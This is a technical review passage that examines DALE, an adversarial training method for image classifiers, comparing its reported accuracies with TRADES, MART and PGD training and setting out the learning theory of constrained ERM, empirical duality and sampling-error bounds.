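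The MNIST results are closer together. DALE with $\rho = 1.0$ reached 99.1% clean accuracy and 94.5% under PGD¹⁰, compared with 98.9% and 94.0% for TRADES, 98.9% and 93.5% for MART, and 98.1% and 93.1% for PGD training. Ordinary training gave 99.3% and 1.46%. The differences between DALE and TRADES are too small to favor either method.

It's also unclear how the limit on the clean loss affected training on MNIST, because Robey and colleagues specify the robust loss only for CIFAR-10. The appendix recommends $\rho = 0.1$, but the results are for 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. A digit classifier with 99% accuracy usually has an average cross-entropy well below 0.1. If DALE used cross-entropy as its robust loss on MNIST, none of the three limits would have had any effect after the first moments of training, and $\nu$ would have gone back to zero. If it used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as on CIFAR-10,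 the limit would have mattered, because minimizing that divergence alone makes all outputs more alike. But a clean loss of 1.0 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gives to the correct digits is only $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, which would be strangely low for a digit classifier.

### Two discrepancies in the CIFAR-10 tables

The table for the sweep over $\rho$ gives a clean accuracy of 83.8% at $\rho = 0.8$, instead of the 85.0% reported elsewhere. The FGSM and PGD²⁰ accuracies match to the last digit, so this is probably a copying error and not a second training run, and the difference is a poor guide to how much results vary by chance. The clean accuracy at $\rho = 0.9$ is also 83.8%, so someone may have copied the wrong row. The main table lists the most robust network under $\rho = 1.0$, but the text and the appendix give 1.1. The sweep has a separate entry for 1.0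 with nearly the same results, so this discrepancy matters little.

Robey and colleagues claim, in some form in both their abstract and conclusion, that DALE gives state-of-the-art results and is the only method tested to exceed 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy at once. The first discrepancy makes this borderline at best for the network with $\rho = 0.8$, but the claim still holds because the network with $\rho = 0.7$ reached 85.3% and 50.3%. In his thesis, Robey concludes more modestly that DALE "performs similarly, and in some cases outperforms, the state-of-the-art".

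### The sweep over the clean-loss limit

| Limit $\rho$ | ResNet-18, clean (%) | ResNet-18, PGD²⁰ (%) | ResNet-50, clean (%) | ResNet-50, PGD²⁰ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0 | 1.5 | 93.8 | 16.7 |
| 0.2 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 93.7 | 16.3 |
| 0.3 | 88.7 | 31.2 | 90.1 | 24.8 |
| 0.4 | 86.4 | 44.3 | 86.2 | 38.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 | 86.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.6 | 85.6 | 49.0 | 86.1 | 52.0 |
| 0.7 | 85.3 | 50.3 | 84.7 | 51.4 |
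| 0.8 | 83.8 (or 85.0) | 50.1 | 84.3 | 50.8 |
| 0.9 | 83.8 | 51.3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| 1.0 | 82.2 | 51.2 | 82.1 | 50.1 |
| 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 | 80.4 | 49.9 |

For the ResNet-18, the limit behaves much as the theory predicts. A tight limit gives almost an ordinary network, and loosening it makes the network more robust but lowers its clean accuracy. Raising the limit, $\rho$, from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points and increases robustness by 36.5 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.1 lowers clean accuracy by another 3.9 points and increases robustness by only 3.3. Most users would therefore want $\rho$ to be around 0.5 to 0.7 unless robustness were much more important to them than clean accuracy.

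Robey and colleagues describe the same trade-off for both networks, but the ResNet-50 results don't fit it. That network's robustness peaks at $\rho = 0.6$ and then declines, while clean accuracy falls by 5.7 points. The network trained at 0.6 beats the one trained at 1.1 on both measures. With exact optimization, loosening the limit $\rho$ could never worsen the robust loss. Either training failed to find better networks at the looser limits, or the training losses didn't predict accuracy on the test images well. Robustness also jumps 9.4 points between 0.5 and 0.6, where clean accuracy barely moves, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would have shown whether they do.

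### Sampling steps and running time

A second sweep varied the number of Langevin steps in training at $\rho = 1.0$ and did the same for the number of PGD steps:

| Steps | PGD, clean (%) | PGD, PGD²⁰ (%) | DALE, clean (%) | DALE, PGD²⁰ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 23.7 | 87.2 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 36.6 | 85.4 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 87.7 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 84.5 | 43.3 | 82.8 | 50.7 |
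| 5 | 83.6 | 47.9 | 82.5 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 48.1 | 82.2 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 83.0 | 48.3 | 81.0 | 51.4 |

DALE achieves almost all of its robustness within four steps, which at PGD's step size is just enough to reach the edge of the perturbation set. If the sampler needed longer to converge to its distribution, robustness would presumably keep improving with more steps.

DALE outperforms PGD training at every number of steps in the sweep, with the largest gap at one step. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampler, because the two methods also use different losses. PGD used cross-entropy both to find perturbations and to train on them, while DALE used the Kullback–Leibler divergence for both and added a separate loss on clean examples. TRADES with the same numbers of steps would be the right control, but the sweep does not include it.

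The published algorithm starts at $\delta = 0$, but the result for a single step suggests that the code does not start exactly there. The gradient of the divergence is zero at that point, so the network would have trained on images perturbed only by noise, yet it classified 39.0% of the attacked images correctly.

An epoch of DALE takes about 1.5 times as long as an epoch of PGD training and 15 times as long as ordinary training. Two hundred epochs take about 23 hours at the reported speed. The attack steps take up most of this time. One FGSM step adds 25 seconds to an ordinary epoch, and ten PGD steps add 260. Reducing DALE from ten steps to four should therefore save around half the time, while lowering robust accuracy by half a point.

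Robey and colleagues found that training the baselines for 200 epochs instead of 120 made almost no difference, so DALE's longer training is less of a concern. Long training can reduce robustness once the learning rate drops, but Robey says the reported networks are the best checkpoints on a held-out validation set, which removes much of that effect.

### How much of DALE is TRADES

On CIFAR-10, DALE uses the same losses as TRADES and adds very little noise to the search, so it is approximately TRADES with an adaptive weight. The two methods take the same time per epoch, which Robey attributes to the shared search loss.

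Robey comes close to acknowledging this in a footnote to his thesis. He notes that TRADES trains a classifier for stable predictions rather than low adversarial loss, and that the constrained problem can be adapted to do the same by changing its objective. He is right, but this means the experiments solve a different problem from the one in the theory.

Because DALE and TRADES overlap, differences in tuning matter when comparing their results in the main table. The table reports TRADES at a single weight, $w = 6$, following Zhang and colleagues, but reports DALE at the best few of eleven limits, after further searches over its dual step size and noise level. A smaller $w$ would have given TRADES more clean accuracy and less robustness, so the table compares one point on TRADES's trade-off between the two with selected points on DALE's. A fair comparison would vary both $w$ and DALE's limit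 and plot the results together. DALE's runs with fixed weights come within a percentage point of its adaptive results at similar clean accuracy, so such a plot might show little difference between the methods if their remaining settings matched.

All networks had the same weight decay, 0.0035. This could matter a good deal, because robust accuracy is very sensitive to weight decay, and a value that suits DALE may not suit the larger TRADES objective.

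There is some independent support for DALE's results, at least in the sense of a new set of experiments from the same group. The chapter on probabilistic robustness in Robey's thesis includes DALE as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, PGD (%) | SVHN, clean (%) | SVHN, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
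| PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 91.19 | 44.89 |
| TRADES | 80.42 | 48.54 | 86.16 | 54.89 |
| MART | 81.54 | 48.90 | 90.20 | 45.23 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 50.02 | 93.85 | 51.98 |

The CIFAR-10 figures for DALE are nearly the same as before. MART's clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher than in 2021, which narrows DALE's lead. On SVHN, DALE has by far the best clean accuracy of the four, but TRADES is 2.9 points more robust. DALE beats PGD training in both clean accuracy and robustness on both datasets, which is its most dependable advantage if PGD is a reliable test.

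### Why PGD is not enough

Resisting one attack does not prove that a network will resist others. On MNIST, the network trained on FGSM perturbations classified 98.1% of images correctly under FGSM but only 13.0% under PGD¹⁰. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, the ResNet-18 with $\rho = 0.1$ scored 35.6% under FGSM and 1.5% under PGD²⁰. Both networks would have seemed fairly robust if tested only with FGSM. Tests with PGD may also overstate robustness, though less severely.

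Robey explains that one cause is the loss PGD usually maximizes, cross-entropy. Suppose there are ten classes and two possible perturbations of the same image. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of the others slightly less than 0.10. The cross-entropy is high, 2.21, but the prediction is still correct. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the network misclassifies the image even though the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the misclassification. To avoid this, an attacker can take each wrong class in turn and maximize its score minus the correct class's score. If the difference is positive, the image is misclassified.

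This weakness may matter more than usual for DALE. Networks trained with a loose limit on the clean loss are likely to be unsure even about clean images. At $\rho = 0.8$, the correct class gets an average probability of about 0.45 on the training set if the loss equals the limit. Some of the increase in PGD accuracy at larger $\rho$ could come from flatter outputs that weaken the attack. No published experiment has tested this for DALE.

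The usual remedy is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximizing cross-entropy and the other aiming at specific wrong classes. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so a defence cannot stop it just by making gradients useless. Users don't have to tune the attacks, which makes it less likely that bad tuning will weaken them. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracies than the original publications in almost all cases. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still treat it as the standard.

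The drop in accuracy depends on the defence. Robey compared forty-step PGD with APGD, its self-adjusting version, on three ResNet-18 networks. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) gives full AutoAttack figures for TRADES, and *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives them for a fast single-step method on a larger network.

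| Defence on CIFAR-10 | PGD (%) | Stronger attack (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Robey) | 45.91 | 44.36 (APGD) | 1.6 |
| TRADES (Robey) | 47.76 | 43.34 (APGD) | 4.4 |
| MART (Robey) | 48.41 | 45.00 (APGD) | 3.4 |
| TRADES (*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples*) | 51.65 | 48.06 (AutoAttack) | 3.6 |
| Single-step training (*Catastrophic Overfitting*) | 51.31 | 42.43 (AutoAttack) | 8.9 |

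In Robey's comparison, TRADES is 1.9 points ahead of PGD training under PGD but 1.0 point behind it under APGD. DALE has a similar lead over PGD training under PGD and trains on nearly the same losses as TRADES, so DALE's lead could also vanish under APGD. However, other evidence favours TRADES. On the leaderboard, the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues has an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.08%, compared with 44.04% for the original PGD-trained network of Mądry's group, which has the same architecture. The two networks differ in more than their training objective, though.

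No AutoAttack result for DALE seems to exist. The 2021 paper reports only FGSM and PGD, Robey leaves DALE out of the APGD comparison, and the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for perturbations up to 8/255 doesn't list it. If DALE lost as much as the TRADES networks in the table, its accuracy under attack would fall from 50.1% to about 46%. Checking this would take little compute, because in Robey's tests on nine leading networks, a single thirty-step attack on the score differences always came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack.

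### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench ranks defences by their AutoAttack accuracy, and lowers the figure when somebody finds a stronger attack on one. In April 2026, its best network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They measured how robustness depends on the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images, and used the resulting scaling laws to use compute more efficiently than earlier work had. The network is a WideResNet-94-16, far larger than a ResNet-18, trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 real ones.

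*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with a slightly higher accuracy of 75.28%. MeanSparse takes the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. RobustBench also records that an attack adapted to this operation lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. Another defence on RobustBench, based on a neural differential equation, falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker uses perturbations computed on a related network. So even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, particularly for defences that add unusual components to the network.

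A fairer comparison for DALE's ResNet-18, from 2021, is the best ResNet-18 on the leaderboard trained without extra data. That model, from 2022, has 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy. DALE had about the same clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was lower even under the weaker PGD attack. A close variant of the ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy. More data thus seems to have improved the trade-off more than any change of objective in DALE's tables, and it raised both accuracies. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, no amount of data helps. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) goes further by using the internal representations of image-generating models as a training signal in addition to their images, and reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy.

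Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found a gap of 7.6 points. By the same measure, DALE with $\rho = 0.8$ loses 9 points, which was low for its time but is ordinary now. PGD training loses 10 points, TRADES 13 and MART 15.

Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy at this perturbation size to level off near 90%, however much data and computation are used in training. They showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimate that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. Some of the perturbed images no longer match their labels, which violates the assumption behind the perturbation set that no allowed change alters the correct answer.

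## Learning under constraints from a finite sample

DALE measures the clean loss on its training images and compares it with the limit $\rho$. A user wants the clean loss to stay below $\rho$ on unseen images too. Learning theory studies when training results carry over to new data, but its standard theorems cover a single loss.

Those theorems apply to a penalty method because it minimizes one weighted total of the losses, but their guarantee covers only that total, not each loss in it. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) raised this objection in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* before Robey and colleagues did.

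If the sample average of each loss is close to its expectation, a clean loss of 0.3 in training will be about 0.3 on new data. But a penalty with a fixed weight does not ensure that the training loss meets a limit of 0.3. A theory of constrained learning has to cover both meeting the limits on the sample and continuing to meet them on new data.

### PAC, PACC and near-PACC learnability

A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a learner may choose from, for example every ResNet-18 that some setting of the weights can produce. The class is PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if some algorithm works for every tolerance $\tau > 0$ and every failure probability $p > 0$. Given enough samples, it must return a hypothesis whose expected loss is at most $\tau$ above the best in the class, with probability at least $1-p$. How many samples are enough may depend on $\tau$ and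 $p$, but not on the distribution of the data. (The literature usually writes $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ for $\tau$ and $p$.)

With $m$ constraints on average losses, the problem becomes

$$P^\star = \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \le \rho_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

In DALE, $\ell_0$ is the robust loss, and the only constraint limits the clean loss. Each expectation may have its own distribution, so a constraint can apply to one subgroup of the data.

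Chamon and colleagues define a class as PACC learnable, with the extra C for "constrained", if some algorithm returns a hypothesis that satisfies two conditions at once with probability at least $1-p$:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big] - P^\star\Big| \le \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \le \rho_i + \tau \;\text{ for every } i.$$

Near-PACC learnability loosens only the tolerance on optimality, from $\tau$ to $\tau_0 + \tau$, where the constant $\tau_0$ is an error that more data cannot remove. The constraints must still hold to within $\tau$. If $\tau_0$ is as large as $B$, the largest possible loss, the optimality condition always holds and only the constraints restrict the solution. Near-PACC learnability is therefore useful only when $\tau_0$ is small.

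The 2020 definition is more lenient because it only requires the loss to be at most $P^\star + \tau$, which allows losses far below $P^\star$. Since $P^\star$ is the lowest loss that any hypothesis in the class can reach while satisfying the constraints, a hypothesis with a lower loss always violates at least one of them. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, argue for the two-sided condition for this reason. They study constraints that must hold at every data point. The sample version enforces only some of these constraints, so its solution can reach a lower loss by violating the rest.

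### The 2020 theorem on constrained ERM

The obvious learning rule is constrained ERM, which replaces every expectation with a sample average:

$$\hat P^\star = \min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_0(f_\theta(x_n),y_n) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_i(f_\theta(x_n),y_n) \le \rho_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

The constraints may use samples of their own. According to Chamon and Ribeiro's first theorem, this rule is all one needs. For bounded losses, they state, a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable, and constrained ERM learns it from

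$$N \ge C\,\frac{d + \log(1/p)}{\tau^2}$$

samples of each distribution. Here $C$ is a universal constant and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. Learning without constraints needs a sample of the same order, so they conclude that constraints do not make learning harder.

The proof uses uniform convergence, which means that with probability at least $1-p$,

$$\bigg|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)\bigg| \le \zeta(N,p) \quad\text{for all } \theta \text{ at once},$$

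where the sampling error $\zeta$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, the law of large numbers would be enough. But training chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data and favours those whose sample average happens to be too low, so the bound has to hold for all of them.

Feasibility follows at once. If the average of $\ell_i$ on the sample is at most $\rho_i$, its expectation is at most $\rho_i + \zeta$. Chamon and Ribeiro say that optimality is immediate too. For ordinary ERM it would be. Write $R$ for the expected loss and $\hat R$ for the sample average, and let $\theta^\star$ minimize $R$ and $\hat\theta$ minimize $\hat R$. Then

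$$R(\hat\theta) \le \hat R(\hat\theta) + \zeta \le \hat R(\theta^\star) + \zeta \le R(\theta^\star) + 2\zeta.$$

The middle inequality holds because $\theta^\star$ was among the candidates when the learner picked $\hat\theta$. In constrained ERM, $\theta^\star$ is a candidate only if it also satisfies the constraints on the sample. When a constraint matters, the best hypothesis usually lies at its limit, so a little sampling noise can make that hypothesis violate the constraint on the sample.

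### Two hypotheses and a fatal constraint

Chamon and colleagues give an example in which this happens almost surely. The class contains only two linear functions, $\theta^\top x = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$ with $\theta = (1,1)$ and $\theta = (1,0)$. Half of the data have $x = (u,-u)$ and $y = -1$, where $u$ is uniform between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. The other half have $x = (0,v)$ and $y = 1$, where $v$ is uniform between 0 and $1/4$. The objective is the expected value of $|y\,\theta^\top x|$.

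With $\theta = (1,1)$, $u$ and $-u$ cancel, so only the $v$ half contributes, and the value is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18 = \tfrac1{16}$. With $\theta = (1,0)$, only the $u$ half contributes. The average of $|u|$ is $1/4$, so the value is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac18$, and $(1,1)$ is the better hypothesis.

There are two constraints, each with its own distribution, and $y = 1$ in both:

| Data | Constraint | In expectation | On a sample with average $\bar u$ |
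|---|---|---|---|
| $x = (-1,u)$ | $\mathbb{E}[y\,\theta^\top x] \le -1$ | $\theta_1 \ge 1$ | $\theta_1 \ge 1 + \bar u\,\theta_2$ |
| $x = (-u,1)$ | $\mathbb{E}[y\,\theta^\top x] \le 1$ | $\theta_2 \le 1$ | $\theta_2 \le 1 + \bar u\,\theta_1$ |

In expectation, both hypotheses satisfy both constraints, so $P^\star = 1/16$. On a sample, $(1,1)$ satisfies the upper constraint only if $\bar u \le 0$ and the lower one only if $\bar u \ge 0$, so it is feasible only if $\bar u$ is exactly zero, which has probability zero for a continuous variable. The hypothesis $(1,0)$ is always feasible. Constrained ERM therefore returns $(1,0)$, with value $1/8$, however large the sample is. Ordinary ERM, which ignores the constraints, returns $(1,1)$ once the sample is large enough.

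Failure is certain because both constraints use the same draws of $u$. With independent draws, $(1,1)$ would remain feasible a quarter of the time, but this would still not satisfy the definition, which must hold for every failure probability $p$. Chamon and colleagues state that constrained ERM is near-PACC here with $\tau_0 = 3/8$, but the two values differ by $1/16$, so $\tau_0 = 1/16$ is enough.

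The example refutes the 2020 theorem as stated. A class of two hypotheses is PAC learnable and the losses are bounded, yet constrained ERM misses the optimum by $1/16$ at every sample size. Its loss is too high to meet even the lenient 2020 definition. The half of the theorem about feasibility still holds, so whatever constrained ERM returns satisfies the constraints on new data to within $\zeta$.

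It is less clear how much this matters for neural networks. A rich class probably contains hypotheses that are nearly as good as the best one and satisfy the constraints with a margin, so losing the best one would do less harm than in a class of only two. *AL-CoLe* proves a version of the claim along these lines. If the losses are twice differentiable in the parameters, and the gradients and curvature at the solution meet certain conditions, constrained ERM satisfies even the two-sided PACC definition. These conditions exclude the two-hypothesis example, since a class of two isolated points has no gradients. But they concern the solution of a particular problem, and PAC learnability does not imply them.

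### Loosening and tightening the sample constraints

Loosening every sample constraint from $\rho_i$ to $\rho_i + \zeta$ can stop noise from excluding the best hypothesis. Whenever uniform convergence holds, $\theta^\star$ is then among the candidates, and the chain of inequalities holds again. The rule then returns a hypothesis whose loss is at most $P^\star + 2\zeta$ and which exceeds each limit by at most $2\zeta$. In the example with $N = 10{,}000$, $\bar u$ has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so loosening by 0.01 keeps $(1,1)$ among the candidates in more than 99.9% of samples.

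This restores the main conclusion of the 2020 theorem under the 2020 definition, but for a slightly different rule. The idea predates the theorem. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, describe a 2002 result on minimizing one type of classification error subject to a limit on the other. Cannon and colleagues loosened the limit on the sample and obtained the same pair of guarantees for any class of finite VC dimension.

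Loosening doesn't help with the two-sided definition, because it can let in a hypothesis that is too good. Suppose the limit on the clean loss is 0.8 and there are two networks:

| Network | Robust loss | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.801 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Only B satisfies the constraint, so $P^\star = 1.4$. A rule that loosens the constraint by 0.01 returns A, whose robust loss is 0.4 below $P^\star$. If A's clean loss were exactly 0.8, A would be the right answer and $P^\star$ would be 1.0. Distinguishing these two cases takes roughly a million images, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If A's clean loss exceeded 0.8 by only $10^{-6}$, it would take about a trillion. No learning rule has a sample size that is enough for every distribution, so even a class of two networks can fail to be PACC learnable in the two-sided sense.

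The definition is arguably at fault here, since network A is a good solution for anyone who tolerates an excess of 0.001 in the clean loss. But the example does show that the optimal value can jump when a limit moves slightly, and then an estimate of $P^\star$ from data means little. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) likewise warns that relaxing constraints can radically change the set of permitted hypotheses. Chamon and colleagues also object to loosening the constraints on practical grounds. A tight estimate of $\zeta$ is rarely available, and the loosened problem is still a non-convex constrained problem, for which it can be hard to find any permitted network.

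Tightening the sample constraints instead, to rule out any excess, can fail in the same way. Rigollet and Tong show this with a distribution and two classifiers. Every weighted combination of the classifiers that keeps one type of error strictly below a limit $a$ has a rate of the other type at least $a$ higher than that of the best combination. With a limit of 5%, the increase is at least five percentage points, no matter how small the safety margin or how large the sample. They solve this by replacing the count of errors with a continuous convex loss. They can then guarantee that the limit holds with high probability, without increasing the other error much.

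### The empirical dual problem

Chamon and colleagues, like Chamon and Ribeiro before them, turn to the dual. They weight each constraint violation on the sample by a multiplier $\nu_i \ge 0$ and add it to the objective:

$$\hat L(\theta,\nu) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_0(f_\theta(x_n),y_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\nu_i\bigg[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_i(f_\theta(x_n),y_n) - \rho_i\bigg].$$

The empirical dual problem is

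$$\hat D^\star = \max_{\nu\ge 0}\;\min_\theta\;\hat L(\theta,\nu).$$

DALE's training loop is an approximate method for solving this problem with a single constraint.

This is formally the dual of constrained ERM, but weak duality gives only $\hat D^\star \le \hat P^\star$, with no general bound on the difference for neural networks. The value $\hat P^\star$ may also be the wrong target. In the example with two hypotheses, $\hat P^\star$ is about $1/8$ in large samples, while the true optimum is $1/16$.

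Chamon and colleagues compare $\hat D^\star$ with the dual of the true problem instead. Let $L$ be the Lagrangian with expectations in place of sample averages, and $D^\star$ the corresponding dual value. For fixed multipliers, $L$ and $\hat L$ are both weighted totals of losses, and minimizing them over $\theta$ involves no constraints. Uniform convergence of each loss therefore gives

$$\big|\hat L(\theta,\nu) - L(\theta,\nu)\big| \le \Big(1 + \sum_i\nu_i\Big)\zeta \quad\text{for all } \theta,$$

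and the two minima over $\theta$ can't differ by more than this either. With a single multiplier of 0.2 and $\zeta = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.012. Sampling noise can no longer throw a hypothesis out of the competition. It only changes its total a little. The remaining difference, between $D^\star$ and $P^\star$, is the duality gap of the true problem, which has nothing to do with sampling.

However, the multipliers in this bound also depend on the sample, and they can grow with its size. In the two-hypothesis example, when $\bar u$ is positive, $(1,1)$ violates one sample constraint by $\bar u$ and $(1,0)$ violates neither. The maximization raises the multiplier of the violated constraint until the empirical Lagrangian is the same at $(1,1)$ as at $(1,0)$, which happens at about $1/(16\bar u)$. For a typical positive $\bar u$, that is around 22 with 10,000 samples and around 220 with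 a million. The multiplier grows as fast as $\zeta$ shrinks, so their product stays constant, and $\hat D^\star$ is about $1/8$. When $\bar u$ is negative, $\hat D^\star$ does approach $1/16$. The empirical dual therefore has the wrong value in half of all samples in this example, which Chamon and colleagues use to motivate the empirical dual.

Their theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that some hypothesis satisfies all the constraints with a margin, both in expectation and on the sample. This assumption keeps the multipliers bounded. In the example, both hypotheses have $\theta_1 = 1$, which is exactly the limit. The reasons to prefer the dual to constrained ERM are therefore that it needs only unconstrained training for fixed multipliers, and that it is proven to work when the constraints can be met with a margin and the class is rich enough.

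How much room there is depends on the data distribution, and a problem with less room has larger multipliers and needs more samples. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, conclude that the existing guarantees for such methods are not distribution-free, even where the definitions make them look so. They propose an explicitly weaker standard, universal learnability, in which the required sample size may depend on the distribution. Networks A and B are no longer an obstacle under that standard, because the loosening can shrink slowly as the sample grows, and the rule rejects A once the loosening is well below 0.001.

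### How large the sampling error is

All of these guarantees depend on $\zeta$, and there are two standard ways to bound it. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of examples on which the class can produce every possible pattern of losses above and below a threshold. For losses between 0 and $B$, Chamon and colleagues give

$$\zeta = B\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \log\frac{4(2N)^d}{p}\right]}.$$

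Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit pure noise. Give each example a random sign $\sigma_n = \pm1$, find the hypothesis whose losses agree best with the signs, and average over the signs and the samples:

$$R_N = \mathbb{E}\bigg[\sup_\theta\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma_n\,\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)\bigg], \qquad \zeta = 2BR_N + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{2N}}.$$

The last term accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample. For $N = 50{,}000$, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, with $B = 1$ and $p = 0.01$, it is

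$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 100}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.0068.$$

(A bound on errors in both directions needs $\log(2/p)$, which makes the term 0.0073.) Lowering $p$ to 0.0001 for more certainty raises the term only to 0.0096. Small groups are more of a problem, since a constraint on a subgroup with 500 examples has a term of 0.068. The value $B = 1$ suits error rates, but cross-entropy has no upper limit unless the predicted probabilities have a positive minimum. If that minimum is 0.0001, $B$ is 9.2 and the term for the full training set grows to 0.062.

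The complexity of the class usually costs far more. The VC form gives these values for the same $N$, $B$ and $p$:

| VC dimension $d$ | Sampling error $\zeta$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 1.52 |

An estimate of a loss between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1, so the bound $\zeta$ is uninformative once the VC dimension $d$ exceeds about 4,300. A ResNet-18 has around 11 million weights, and a network's VC dimension is generally at least of the order of its number of weights. At $d = 11$ million, reducing $\zeta$ to 0.1 would require about 27 billion images.

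The Rademacher form can be much tighter for classes with small weights. For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most $W$, inputs of length at most $X$ and a loss that changes no faster than the function's output, $R_N$ is at most $WX/\sqrt N$. With $WX = 10$, the complexity term $2R_N$ is at most 0.09, about 13 times the confidence term. The Rademacher form doesn't help with a network that can memorize its training set, as large image networks can even when the labels are random. Such a network can make errors exactly where $\sigma_n = +1$. Its average agreement with the signs is then $1/2$, so $2R_N = 1$ and the bound is vacuous again.

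For networks like DALE's, therefore, neither form of the bound can be used to determine whether a limit of 0.8 on the training images will hold on new ones. The theory also needs uniform convergence for the robust loss, and taking the maximum over perturbations can produce a richer set of functions than the clean loss does. Checking the clean loss directly is much easier. For a single trained network and 10,000 images that played no part in training or tuning, the bound has no complexity term, and with $B = 1$ and $p = 0.01$ the measured average is within 0.016 of the true average.

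## Why the duality gap can be small when losses are not convex

More data does not shrink the duality gap between the true dual value $D^\star$ and the true optimum $P^\star$. The gap was 1/2 when there were only two classifiers to choose from. A neural network can represent far more classifiers, and under some conditions this closes the gap.

### Mixing predictions across inputs

Suppose a model can predict either A or B for an input. Prediction A has an objective loss of 0 and a constraint loss of 1. Prediction B has an objective loss of 1 and a constraint loss of 0. The average constraint loss may not exceed 0.5. If there is only one input, the model has to predict B, so the constrained optimum is 1. The Lagrangian is $0.5\nu$ for A and $1-0.5\nu$ for B. The smaller of the two is largest at $\nu = 1$, so the dual value is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5.

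If the inputs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model can predict A below 0.5 and B above it. Both average losses are then 0.5, so the constraint holds and the optimum falls to 0.5. The dual value is still 0.5, because minimizing the Lagrangian involves the same choice at each input as before, so the duality gap is now zero.

With $n$ equally likely inputs, the model can predict A for at most half of them. There is no gap if $n$ is even. If $n$ is odd, one input is left over that the model cannot split, and the gap is $1/(2n)$, which is 1/6 for three inputs and about 0.00001 for 50,001. Only inputs that are individually likely cause a noticeable gap. There are finitely many 8-bit images, but each is so improbable that any gap is negligible.

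Convex losses close the gap differently, because the model can blend the two predictions at a single input, and each loss of the blend is at most the average of the two original losses. Non-convex losses don't guarantee this. The usual example is a rate, where each decision counts as 0 or 1. Chamon and colleagues trained a logistic model to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and required its rate of positive predictions in any racial group to be at most one percentage point above the overall rate. Without the constraint, the rate was 52.2% for African-Americans and 38.4% overall. The constraint reduced this difference to 1.5 points on test data, slightly over the limit.

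### Strong duality through splicing

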